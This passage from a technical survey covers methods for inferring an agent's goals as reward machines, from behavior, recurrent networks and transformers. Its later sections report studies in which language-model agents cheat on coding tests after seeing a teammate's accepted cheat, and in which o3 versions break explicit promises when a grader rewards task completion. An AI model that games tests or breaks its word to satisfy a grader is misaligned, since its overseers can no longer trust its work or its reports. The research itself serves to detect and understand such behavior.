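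The search also cannot determine the labels of the wet robot's charger and lava tiles, because the episode ends there and the robot makes no later choices that could reveal how those tiles change its memory. The solver may therefore give the charger the same label as the plain tiles. A reward machine assigns rewards by label, so it could not then reward the robot for reaching the charger without also rewarding it for crossing plain tiles. Giving the charger and lava their own labels before fitting the rewards avoids this. Shehab and colleagues did not face the problem, because their two test tasks repeat indefinitely.

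### How long the histories must be and what remains undetermined

The sufficient history length is the same as with known labels, |S|u² for |S| states and at most u nodes. The proof again works by removing loops. Shehab and colleagues state the result in terms of whether a solution exists, but their proof shows that any combination of labels and transitions that satisfies every pair up to this length also satisfies every longer pair.

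For the patrol task with unknown labels, histories of nine steps were enough in practice, while histories of six steps left 1,152 solutions. Six steps were enough when the labels were known.

As before, some of these solutions differ only in naming, but now the labels can be renamed as well as the nodes. The starting node and the label of state 1 are fixed, so a machine with |U| nodes and m labels appears under (|U| − 1)! × (m − 1)! namings. For the patrol task this is 3! × 3! = 36, so the 1,152 solutions amount to 32 different answers. The final answer is a set of numbered groups of tiles, and the investigator has to look at the map to see which group is the water.

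### Choosing pairs that split the candidates

On the patrol grid there are about 382,000 state histories of up to nine steps, and they form 414 million distinguishing pairs. Shehab and colleagues therefore solve the problem for short histories first and then choose which longer ones to examine:

1. Take a sample of the solutions that remain.
2. For each sampled solution, search at random for two histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same state and that this solution sends to the same node.
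3. Score each pair by how evenly it divides the sample. The score is the number of candidates that send both histories to one node or the number that send them to different nodes, whichever is smaller.
4. Look up the agent's action probabilities after the 250 pairs with the highest scores.
5. Add every pair after which the agent acts differently, solve again, and repeat with longer histories until the remaining solutions differ only in their names.

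If the agent acts differently after two histories that end in the same state, we can rule out every candidate that sends both histories to the same node. If it acts the same way after both, we can't rule out any candidate, because the agent can take the same action in that state at two different nodes.

An even split is still the best choice. Suppose each candidate is equally likely to be correct, and let x be the share of candidates that send both histories to the same node. The agent acts differently after the two histories with probability at most 1 − x, and when it does, those candidates are eliminated. On average, a test therefore eliminates at most x(1 − x) of the candidates, which is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals one quarter.

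Suppose the search on the wet robot's grid has settled everything except whether tiles X, Y and Z are each plain or drying tiles, which leaves eight candidates. In fact, only Y dries the robot. All the histories below end on P, where the robot's direction shows whether it is wet. The "dry path" never touches water, and the "wet path" comes straight from water.

| Histories compared | Candidates with one node | Candidates with two nodes | Robot's behavior | Candidates left |
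|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry path; water, then X | 4 | 4 | different | 4 |
| Dry path; water, then Y | 2 | 2 | same | 4 |
| Wet path; water, then Y | 2 | 2 | different | 2 |
| Dry path; water, then Z | 1 | 1 | different | 1 |

After the path through X the robot is still wet, so it goes north instead of east. That eliminates the four candidates in which X dries it. Comparing the dry path with the path through Y eliminates no candidates, even though the robot behaves just as it would if Y dried it. Comparing the path through Y with the wet path settles the question without any new histories.

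An uneven test eliminates fewer candidates on average. Under seven of the eight candidates, a route through water and then all three tiles ends in the same node as the dry path. A difference in behavior would eliminate all seven, but it occurs only if all three tiles are plain. The expected number eliminated is 7 × 1/8, or less than one, compared with 4 × 1/2 = 2 for the even split.

Extending a history can help even if the extension leaves the true machine in the same node, contrary to the claim Shehab and colleagues use to motivate the method. In the previous section's hand-worked example, extending *other* to *other, other* left the robot dry but eliminated half of the remaining tables. The algorithm does not depend on the claim, since it ranks pairs only by how they divide the candidates. A more practical weakness is that it scores each pair separately, so many of the 250 chosen pairs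 could split the candidates in the same way, making all but one of them redundant.

### Results on two grids

Both tests used a 4×4 grid on which the robot sometimes slips. In the pick-and-drop task, it repeatedly visits a pickup tile and then a drop-off tile while avoiding four danger tiles. When the search used every history of up to nine steps, it returned 12 solutions, all renamings of the true one.

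The experiment started with histories of three steps, which allowed more than 150,000 solutions, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. The active method reached the true set in all 15 trials by length 12 when it sampled 100 models per round, and by length 18 when it sampled 50. Pairs chosen at random had ruled out almost nothing by length 20.

In the patrol task, the active method started from the 1,152 solutions at length six. With 200 sampled models, it narrowed these to the 36 true solutions by length 13 in about 97% of 30 trials, and with 100 models it did so in 83%. Random pairs still left 378 solutions on average.

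| Patrol task | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Number of histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Distinguishing pairs stored | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Total run time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The memory comparison somewhat overstates the active method's advantage, because the full search didn't need most of its 414 million pairs either. The researchers gave the solver only 5,000 random pairs for each final tile, or at most 80,000 in total, and it still found the answer. The active method spent most of its run time at the start of the search. Solving the problem for histories of six steps took 2,350 seconds, and finding good pairs took another 1,128. All the later solving took about 67 seconds.

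### Limits of the joint search

Shehab and colleagues present the work as a foundation rather than a finished tool. It assumes a finite set of states and actions and an investigator who knows the history policy exactly. They suggest estimating the policy with the statistical test from their earlier paper. With four actions and a 5% threshold, that test needs at least 13 visits after each history. The patrol search examined up to 3,500 new histories over seven rounds, so estimating the policy for all 3,500 would take at least 45,500 visits, each at the end of a prescribed route.

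The stopping rule can also be too strict. The search continues until the solutions differ only in their names, but solutions can differ in other ways and still predict the same behavior, as with the label of the robot's charger. Shehab and colleagues propose stopping once all remaining solutions are policy-equivalent, but their algorithm does not yet test for this.

The learned labels also apply to only one map. They list which tiles belong together, so if the water moves, the investigator has to learn them again. Shehab and colleagues suggest learning labels from images using pretrained models.

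They describe their framework as the first to learn both the labels and the machine from state histories alone. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* had already learned both from video in 2024, though by a cruder method. It groups similar video frames and treats every large group as a subgoal, assuming that demonstrators spend more time at subgoals than elsewhere. One demonstration was enough for stacking three blocks, and six were enough for placing three blocks in any order.

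This would probably miss the wet robot's water tiles, because the robot enters them only by accident and so rarely visits them. The machine also records only the latest subgoal, because reaching a subgoal always leads to its own node. It could not represent a task such as "red, blue, red, green", where the right move from red depends on whether blue has already happened.

### When the labels come from unreliable sensors

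Sometimes the list of events is known but the detectors make mistakes. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, handle this by giving each event a probability. Even a good detector can be wrong often if the event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the 2026 extension of that work, gives the example of a coffee sensor that is 99% accurate on a grid where 2 of 108 tiles have coffee. When it reports coffee, the chance that coffee is there is

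(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 65%.

The method draws several possible label sequences for each episode from these probabilities. It then looks for a machine that balances simplicity against the number of sequences it gets wrong, giving more weight to sequences that are drawn more often. The method requires knowing for certain whether each episode reached the goal, failed or remained unfinished.

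Agents trained with these machines solved three office tasks when a reported event was real 90% of the time. At 80%, they did worse on the hardest task. In a separate test at 80%, the agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four and did much worse at five. If each of five detections is right 80% of the time, all five are right only about 33% of the time. The 2024 version became very slow below 75% when every relevant sensor was noisy.

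The method also treats repeated readings as independent evidence. In the coffee example, a robot that stays on the same tile for two more steps becomes 96% confident that it has coffee, although it has learned nothing new.

These experiments measured how well the agents performed, which is weak evidence that the reward machines were correct. In one test, agents with a learned reward machine outperformed agents with the correct one, because false alarms were less likely to end their episodes early. The learned reward machines can also omit necessary steps. For example, if the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, the method learns "reach the office" and leaves out the coffee step.

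*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) improves its estimate of the labeling function as it learns the reward machine. According to Parać and colleagues, the method assumes that a given state always has the same label, so it fails if the layout changes between episodes.

### Neural networks that learn their own symbols

A neural network can learn labels from images, where listing the states is impossible. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, start with a known automaton and train a network to recognize its symbols. The network gives each symbol p a probability gₜ(p) at time t. If T(p) is the transition matrix for p, the probabilities of the nodes, written as a row vector qₜ, follow

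qₜ = Σₚ gₜ(p) · qₜ₋₁T(p).

This is the same calculation as in the SAT problem, with multiplication in place of "and" and addition in place of "or". The probabilities change smoothly with the network's weights, so ordinary training can adjust the weights until the predicted rewards match the observed ones.

Some wrong assignments of symbols fit all possible data. Umili and colleagues call these "unremovable reasoning shortcuts". In one of their tasks, an agent has to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order. If the reward depends only on how many of the three it has visited, a network that swaps the symbols for the pickaxe and the door still predicts every reward correctly. This swap is an error because the automaton's symbols have meanings from the start, but it would be harmless for Shehab and colleagues, whose labels have no meaning until someone looks at the map.

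*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) learns the automaton as well. On eight navigation tasks, with either coordinates or images as input, its agents generally earned more reward than agents with ordinary recurrent networks. The advantage was clearest when the task included something to avoid. Allowing 30 nodes instead of five made little difference. However, Dewidar and Umili gave the model the true number of symbols, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also judged the model by the agents' rewards, not by whether the automaton was correct.

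Two other methods need neither the label list nor the probabilities that neural reward machines use. Krug and Neider replace labels with formulas about the state, such as one that specifies a range of coordinates, and revise the machine whenever it predicts the wrong reward. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) uses integer programming to find events that explain the observed rewards.

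| Method | What it is told about the labels | Needs observed rewards or outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Shehab and colleagues | Maximum number | No |
| *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* | Nothing | No |
| Parać and colleagues | The list and noisy detections | Yes |
| *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* | The list and uncertain observations | Yes |
| Umili and colleagues | The list and the automaton | Yes |
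| Dewidar and Umili | True number | Yes |
| Krug and Neider | Possible formulas or templates | Yes |
| Hyde and Santos | Nothing | Yes |

The methods that need rewards recover the rewarded task, as L∗ does with a success signal. To study the agent's own goal instead, an investigator could try adapting the neural version by training it to predict the agent's actions from the current state and node. The nodes would then have to account for the agent's behavior, as in the SAT search, but the adapted method would lack that search's guarantee that long enough histories determine the answer.

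## Applying the methods to recurrent and transformer agents

The methods described so far are easier to apply to a trained neural network than to an animal such as a mouse, because the investigator can choose the situations the network faces instead of relying on whatever behavior the animal happened to produce. The network's weights determine its behavior, and anyone with access to them can copy, run and edit the network. However, the methods' guarantees are less secure for networks, because they assume that the agent's memory is a small finite-state machine, and a network's memory may only resemble one.

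### Reading action probabilities directly

From recorded behavior, the strict test needed about 1,270 visits after each of two histories to tell a probability of 0.5 from 0.6. A small policy network outputs its action probabilities, so one run per history is enough. The investigator can also replay rare histories, such as a path that crosses water three times, or join the start of one history to the end of another. If two histories joined this way share their last six steps and the robot still acts differently, the cause is something earlier in the history. The two parts have to meet on the same tile, because otherwise the network receives a jump that the grid never produces, and its response may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves.

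Choosing histories that split the remaining candidates is still useful when exact probabilities are available, because the number of possible histories is unchanged. With five labels, there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 label sequences of length nine, which form nearly two trillion pairs. A network that takes a millisecond per sequence can process them all in 33 minutes, but an agent that takes a second per sequence would take 23 days. Each additional label in the sequence multiplies the time by five.

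Reading the probabilities exactly also creates a difficulty, because in the lemma that Shehab and colleagues use, any difference in action probabilities puts two histories in different nodes. A network might turn toward the drying tile with probability 0.902 after one wet path and 0.897 after another, and the lemma would count these as a distinguishing pair. The investigator therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference to ignore. If every wet history gives a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 and every dry one between 0.05 and 0.15, any tolerance from 0.1 to just under 0.7 separates the two groups. If the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, no tolerance will work, and the network's memory is probably not close to a small machine.

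Sampling error returns when the agent is a language model that reasons before it acts. The probability of an action is then a sum over all the reasoning texts that could have led to it, which are too many to list. The investigator has to estimate the probability by running the agent repeatedly and counting how often it takes the action. With 84 runs, an observed rate of 50% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

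### Where a network keeps its memory

A recurrent network carries a vector h, its hidden state, from one step to the next:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Here xₜ is the current observation and g is the trained update rule. Anything the network retains about the past is in h, which is typically dozens or hundreds of unlabeled numbers. If the robot has a wet flag, the flag is some pattern in those numbers.

A transformer keeps its context, the full sequence of observations and actions so far, instead of a vector of this kind. Each of its layers combines information from different positions in that sequence. It can recompute at every step whether the robot is wet, using the latest water or drying tile in the context. An investigator can therefore change the transformer's memory by editing the context. Replacing the water tile with a plain one removes the evidence that the robot got wet, apart from clues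 such as the robot's later moves.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A trained network can serve as the teacher that the L∗ algorithm needs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L∗ to recurrent networks trained to accept or reject strings. The network answers a membership query by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can check a proposed automaton against the network on infinitely many strings.

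To solve this, they build a second, cruder automaton from the network's hidden states. It starts with all hidden states in one group, and the program explores it in parallel with the automaton that L∗ proposes. When the two classify a string differently, the program runs the network on it. Either the L∗ automaton was wrong, and the string is a counterexample, or the grouping was too coarse, and the program splits a group. Every node in the final automaton therefore corresponds to a real difference in how the network classifies some strings. Agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

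The method recovered seven standard test languages in under two seconds each. For networks trained on random automata with up to ten nodes, it recovered the exact language in 36 of 54 trials, with a limit of 30 seconds per trial. It also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the method found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". The method never found a usable automaton for that network. After three minutes, L∗ had proposed one with 134 nodes, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

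An investigator with a policy instead of a classifier can ask L∗ a yes-or-no question about behavior, such as whether the robot would go north from tile P after a given history. That covers one decision on one tile. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted whole policies:

1. They ran the trained policy and recorded its hidden states and its processed observations.
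2. They trained two small networks to compress these vectors into codes whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
3. They inserted the two networks into the policy, so that all memory and all observations passed through the codes. Where performance dropped, they trained the result further to match the original's action probabilities.
4. They listed the codes that occurred, treated each memory code as a node, and merged equivalent nodes.

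The result is a Moore machine, a finite automaton that outputs an action at each node. In three synthetic environments where the researchers knew the smallest correct machine, the method found it in 11 of 12 configurations. In the video game Pong, it reduced 373 nodes to three without lowering the score. Each of the three nodes outputs a different action, and the next node depends only on the current observation, so the policy uses no memory. In Bowling, the machine played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

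The machine can differ from the original network in rare situations. In Breakout, the original policy scored 773 and the best machine scored 423, partly because the machine never pressed the button that restarts play after the first board. If an investigator is looking for a rule about a rare event, such as falling into water, the conversion could lose that rule.

Nodes can also reflect accidents of training. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found a Pong policy that entered one of three action loops at the start of each round, depending on a tiny shift in the ball's position between odd and even rounds. They removed all the loops but one, and the policy still won every point. After similar pruning, policies for all seven Atari games they studied kept their scores without using any input from the screen. The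 games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions could work. In a lunar-landing task with random variation, pruning left 184 or more decision points, and in randomized Atari games the machines were too large to analyze.

A search for distinguishing pairs could record the three Pong loops as separate nodes, making the goal appear to have three stages when it does not. Pruning removes such nodes, but it requires a score, and an investigator who does not know the agent's goal has none. The investigator could prune against each candidate goal in turn. If the agent could lose a branch without doing worse on a candidate goal, that goal does not explain the branch.

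### Shortcuts in transformers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the steps in an episode, so it cannot update an automaton's node one step at a time. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* how it can still compute the node. Each label acts as a function on the nodes. For the robot, *water* sends both "dry" and "wet" to "wet", *drying* sends both to "dry", and a plain tile changes neither. A network can combine neighboring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, so eight labels take three rounds instead of eight. The number of layers needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the episode's length. Many automata need even fewer layers. The drying rule, for example, only requires finding the latest water or drying tile.

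*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for transformers that compute at very low precision. For any DFA and any maximum length, one of these transformers gives the same answer as the DFA on every sequence up to that length. The theorem does not cover longer sequences.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. On the automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, the transformer's accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences, while a recurrent network's accuracy stayed perfect. The transformer probably counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd,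 which fails for counts it has rarely seen.

Suppose a robot must use the left charger after an even number of bells and the right one after an odd number. A reward machine with two nodes can represent this goal, but a transformer trained on episodes with up to 20 bells might store the count instead. An investigator who tested histories of up to nine steps would recover the two-node machine and wrongly expect it to predict the robot's choice after 30 bells. The guarantee that histories of |S|u² steps suffice does not apply, because it assumes that returning to the same tile and node restores the agent's situation, whereas a network that counts bells can return with a different count.

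Extracting an automaton from a transformer requires constructing step-by-step transitions that the network does not compute. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) study transformers that classify whole strings. They treat the network's final summary vector for a string as a hidden state, and the change in that vector when the string grows by one symbol as a transition. They then apply the extraction method for recurrent networks. They describe these transitions as a simulation, since the transformer processes the whole string at once.

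A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's internal activations, checks for a node more directly. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a linear probe that predicts an automaton's current node from the outputs of every layer together. Using all the layers is sensible because a shortcut may compute the node in only one of them. The transformers learned two of the three test languages perfectly but never exceeded 98.3% accuracy on the third, and the difference was clearer in the activations than in the accuracy.

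### From the policy to a goal

All these automata describe what an agent does. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that when earlier work had language models write out the steps of a task as an automaton, those steps encoded a policy rather than a specification of the task. A policy machine can reveal little about what the agent is trying to achieve. In the game Freeway, for example, the trained agent always moves up, so its machine has one node and one action. That is consistent with wanting to cross the road, wanting to reach the top of the screen, or simply having learned to press "up".

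To infer a goal from the policy, the investigator fits rewards to the recovered nodes, as before, and then looks for a situation in which the policy machine and the goal predict different actions. On tile P, both predict that a wet robot will go north, because the drying tile is there. If the investigator moves the drying tile to the south side, a robot that pursues the goal will turn south, while a robot that learned only the move will still go north. In the second case, the reward machine summarized the robot's training well but does not reliably predict what it will do next.

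### Progress through a task and beliefs about the world

An agent may also need memory to know what situation it is in. Suppose some chargers are broken, and the robot can tell only by passing close to them. A robot that has passed a broken charger will head for another one, while a robot in the same place that has not passed it will go straight to the broken one. These histories form a distinguishing pair, so the search will add a node. But both robots have the same goal, to recharge, which doesn't depend on history. The lemma fails because the recorded state leaves out something the agent has learned about the world.

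The synthetic environments of Koul and colleagues show this in a case where the correct machine is known. The agent had to match its action to a hidden mode at every step. In one version, the observations carried no information, so the agent could only track the mode by counting steps through a fixed sequence. The method correctly recovered a machine with ten nodes, all of which help the agent infer the current mode and none of which is a stage of the task.

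The drying rule is open to the same ambiguity. Imagine two robots trained in different worlds:

- Robot A earns its reward from the wet-robot reward machine. Its charger works whether it is wet or dry, but recharging while wet earns nothing.
- Robot B earns a reward whenever its battery gains charge, and its charger does not work on a wet robot.

Both robots track whether they are wet and dry off before recharging, so every method that looks only at ordinary behavior will infer the same machine for both. Robot B dries off only because it has learned that chargers don't work on wet robots. If it learned that a new charger works on wet robots, it would go straight there, while robot A would still dry off first.

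### When seeing a cheat leads to cheating

The same question arises for current language-model agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. Under the rules, agents were not allowed to tailor code to the tests and had to report any problem they could not solve as specified. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. The cheating rate was 94% among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments.

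A two-node reward machine fits the gpt-5.6-luna agents well. They start in a node where cheating is not rewarded, and an accepted cheat in the record moves them to a node where it is. Read literally, this means their goal is to follow the rules until someone else's cheating is accepted. Vaid considers two other explanations. The agents may take the accepted label as permission, which changes their belief about what the system allows but not their goal. Or the record may show them how to cheat, since it contains working code that passes the faulty test.

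Several of the experiments bear on these explanations:

- A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate cut cheating from 96% to 68%. The code in view was the same, so the method explanation cannot account for the drop.
- A sentence saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, with no cheat to copy. With an empty team record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.
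- Showing lone agents a working cheat from an unnamed source raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, so having a method matters somewhat. Attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference there, which the permission explanation does not predict.

Vaid also trained a probe for permission in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating is allowed), agents who saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those who saw the same code without labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, and the probe only shows what information is present in Llama-3.1-8B, so it doesn't explain why gpt-5.6-luna cheated.

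The agents' memory of an accepted cheat was mostly in the conversation context. When agents continued in the same conversation to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A machine fitted to the first set-up would need a lasting "has seen a cheat" node, but most of the effect that node represents disappears when the conversation is not carried over.

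### A test that separates the two readings

An investigator can distinguish a stage of the goal from a belief by varying the event and the belief independently. In Vaid's setting, the event is the acceptance of a teammate's cheat, and the belief is about whether such code will be accepted. The table gives the predictions, with the closest rates Vaid measured.

| Event in the record | Information about acceptance | If the event changes the goal | If the event changes a belief | Closest measured rate |
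|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted cheat | Passing visible tests is enough | Cheats | Cheats | 96% |
| Accepted cheat | An audit reversed the acceptance | Cheats | Does not cheat | 68% |
| None | Passing visible tests is enough | Does not cheat | Cheats | 44% |
| None | None given | Does not cheat | Does not cheat | 6% |

Neither reading explains the rates alone. Information about acceptance changes the rate by 28 points when the record contains a cheat and by 38 when it doesn't. The presence of a cheat changes the rate by 52 or 62 points, depending on the information about acceptance. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different experiments and the lone agents in the third row had no team record. A cheat in the record also shows agents a method. A better experiment would run all the conditions together, give every agent the same working code from an unnamed source, and replace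 "none given" with a clear statement that an audit rejects such code.

Even then, a high rate in the second row would be hard to interpret. An agent may read that an audit reversed one acceptance and still expect its own cheat to get through, in which case the result looks like a change of goal although the agent's belief has not changed. The investigator therefore needs to check separately that the information changed the agents' beliefs, for example by asking them to predict which submissions will pass. With the robots, the investigator can let each one recharge successfully while wet, confirm that it now expects this to work, and then see whether it still dries off.

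### Testing two named goals

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model acts on what its users or developers want or on what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores it in training. The two goals predict the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what people want. To separate them, the researchers further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one coding style and the users prefer the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers used training to change the model's beliefs more deeply than a prompt would, because the model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognize a test.

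Changing a single belief had not worked. In early trials with a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, documents saying that European law required a certain style led the model to conclude that the leadership must want it too. Setting the two parties against each other blocks this inference. If f is a style, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

Δ = logit R(G wants f, D does not) − logit R(D wants f, G does not),

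where R is the share of answers that use f, and logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers also tested conflicts over honesty in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise in 87% of runs when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it rewarded honesty. An early version did so in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

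Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). It identified the right party in most comparisons. The check did not fully succeed for the model trained to please users, which appeared to side slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

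Unlike a search over machines, this approach only compares goals that somebody has already named, so it cannot discover a drying rule. It also requires many training runs. Comparing four parties on three coding styles took 36 separately trained copies of each version of o3, and comparing ten candidate goals would take 270. Its advantage is that it manipulates the belief directly, which no search over recorded histories does. An investigator could use a search to narrow the goals to two or three and then test those this way.

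### A validation protocol with a known answer

Nobody knows the true goal of an ordinary trained agent, so it is hard to judge whether a method has inferred it correctly. Researchers can address this by giving an agent a known goal and checking whether the method recovers it. A full test would have five steps.

**Agents should train on a known reward machine.** The network should receive the robot's position but no wet flag, so that it has to remember, unlike the network in the robot-arm experiment. Dewidar and Umili trained recurrent agents on known temporal logic tasks for comparison with their method, and similar agents would work here. The set should include robots A and B. It should also include some agents whose task needs no memory, to measure how often the method finds memory that is not there.

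**Probes can identify candidate memory variables.** The investigator records the hidden state h on many visits to tile P, half wet and half dry, and computes the mean of each group. The difference m_wet − m_dry gives a direction along which the two groups differ. The routes to P must vary, or the probe may detect that the agent came from the west instead of whether it is wet. A probe can find only variables that the investigator thought to look for. Converting the memory to discrete codes, as Koul and colleagues did, can suggest others.

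**Confirm them by intervention.** A probe shows that information is present, not that the agent uses it. In a recurrent network, replacing all of h proves little, since everything the network remembers is in it. A better test changes only the proposed direction in a wet robot:

h′ = h − (m_wet − m_dry).

Suppose wet robots take the detour 90% of the time and dry ones 10%. If wet robots take it 14% of the time after the edit, the edit has removed 95% of the difference. If they still take it 88% of the time, the probe found something the policy does not use. A random change of the same size should have little effect. In a transformer, the edit has to cover every later position, because the network can otherwise attend to the water tile again.

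Someone who has not seen the true reward machine should run the search for it. The search should tolerate small differences in action probabilities and use histories chosen to distinguish between candidate machines. The confirmed variables provide a check on the result, since each should correspond to a difference between nodes.

The inferred machine should match the true one, except for node names and reward changes that don't affect behavior. It should also predict the agent's actions on histories longer than any used in the search, a test that would expose a counting shortcut. For robot B, the correct answer is a goal with no memory, plus a belief about the charger. A method that reports the drying rule for both robots has recovered their policies but not their goals.

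None of the studies discussed here carries out all five steps on one agent, but researchers have demonstrated parts of each.

| Step | Demonstrated | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Recurrent agents on known temporal logic tasks (Dewidar and Umili) | Pairs of agents with the same behavior for different reasons |
| Probe | Reading an automaton's node from a transformer (*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*); a permission probe (Vaid) | Finding a memory variable that nobody has named |
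| Intervene | Shifting behavior by editing the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, in Anthropic's work as reported by Højmark and colleagues | Switching off a wet flag and measuring the detour rate |
| Infer | Automata from recurrent classifiers (Weiss and colleagues); reward machines from exact policies on small grids (Shehab and colleagues) | A reward machine from memory that a network has learned to keep |
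| Compare | Policy machines against known ones (Koul and colleagues); planted preferences between named parties (Højmark and colleagues) | A planted goal against a planted belief |

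## Checking the inferred goal

A search over goals returns an answer even if the agent's behavior fits several goals equally well, the true goal isn't among the candidates, or the agent pursues its goal less competently than the model assumes. A good fit to the recorded behavior doesn't rule out any of these problems, but each has recognizable signs, and most remedies involve observing the agent somewhere new.

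### When behavior does not decide between goals

Policy equivalence depends on the environment as well as on the two reward machines. A machine that penalizes lava and one that ignores it are equivalent on a map without lava, but adding one lava tile on a useful shortcut is enough to make them lead to different policies.

An investigator who has fitted rewards to two candidate machines can check in a finite number of steps whether they are policy-equivalent. The investigator runs the machines side by side, as Shehab and colleagues do in their proof about history length, and compares the action probabilities of the policies they imply. The probabilities must agree at every combination of a tile, a node of one machine and a node of the other that some history can reach. Two two-node machines on a 64-tile grid have at most 64 × 2 × 2 = 256 such combinations. If the probabilities agree at all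 of them, longer histories from that map cannot distinguish the machines.

### A forbidden configuration in block stacking

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on known labels, explains why behavior does not determine the reward machine in the stacking task with a configuration to avoid. The robot has to produce configuration *a* and then configuration *b*, without passing through configuration *d*. The true machine has four nodes, here called "start", "*a* reached", "succeeded" and "spoiled". A robot that succeeds earns 1 at every step from then on. A robot that passes through *d* earns 0.2 immediately and nothing afterward.

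In both final nodes, the robot's moves no longer affect its reward, so it moves blocks at random. It therefore acts the same way after "*a*, other, *b*" as after "*a*, other, *d*, *b*", although the first history is a success and the second a failure. No distinguishing pair can separate the two nodes.

Much of the variety among the more than 1,000 four-node machines comes from the two final nodes. Each label can leave the robot in its current final node, or send it from either final node to "succeeded" or to "spoiled". The non-stuttering constraint rules out a label that swaps the two nodes. With the labels *a*, *b*, *d* and "other", that gives 3⁴ = 81 arrangements, all with the same behavior. The number grows because *b* and *d* can each lead to either final node, and because the nodes can have different names.

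With a limit of three nodes, only one machine remained, apart from renaming. It merges "succeeded" and "spoiled" into one node where the robot acts at random. The rewards can still differ between the two outcomes. The discount factor is 0.9, so earning 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The merged machine can give a single reward of 10 for *b* and one of 0.2 for *d*, and the robot will avoid *d* exactly as before. But anyone who looks only at the nodes and transitions will see *b* and *d* as two ways to finish the same task.

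The smallest machine therefore compactly summarizes when the robot's behavior changes. It is weaker evidence about what the robot remembers, and it can omit a distinction that matters in another task. If a new task rewarded the robot for clearing the table after a success but not after a failure, only the four-node machine, of the two machines, could represent that.

Simplicity also has more than one definition. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that change over time and resolves ambiguity by preferring, for example, the fewest changes. Preferring few nodes and preferring few changes can select different goals from the same behavior, in which case the data don't determine which goal is correct. An investigator who reports the smallest machine should also report how the larger ones differ from it.

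### Rewards that agree in one environment and differ in another

Researchers who study ordinary rewards call this problem partial identifiability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data, and they identify those rewards for several kinds of data. If an agent follows the causal entropy model, its complete policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change.

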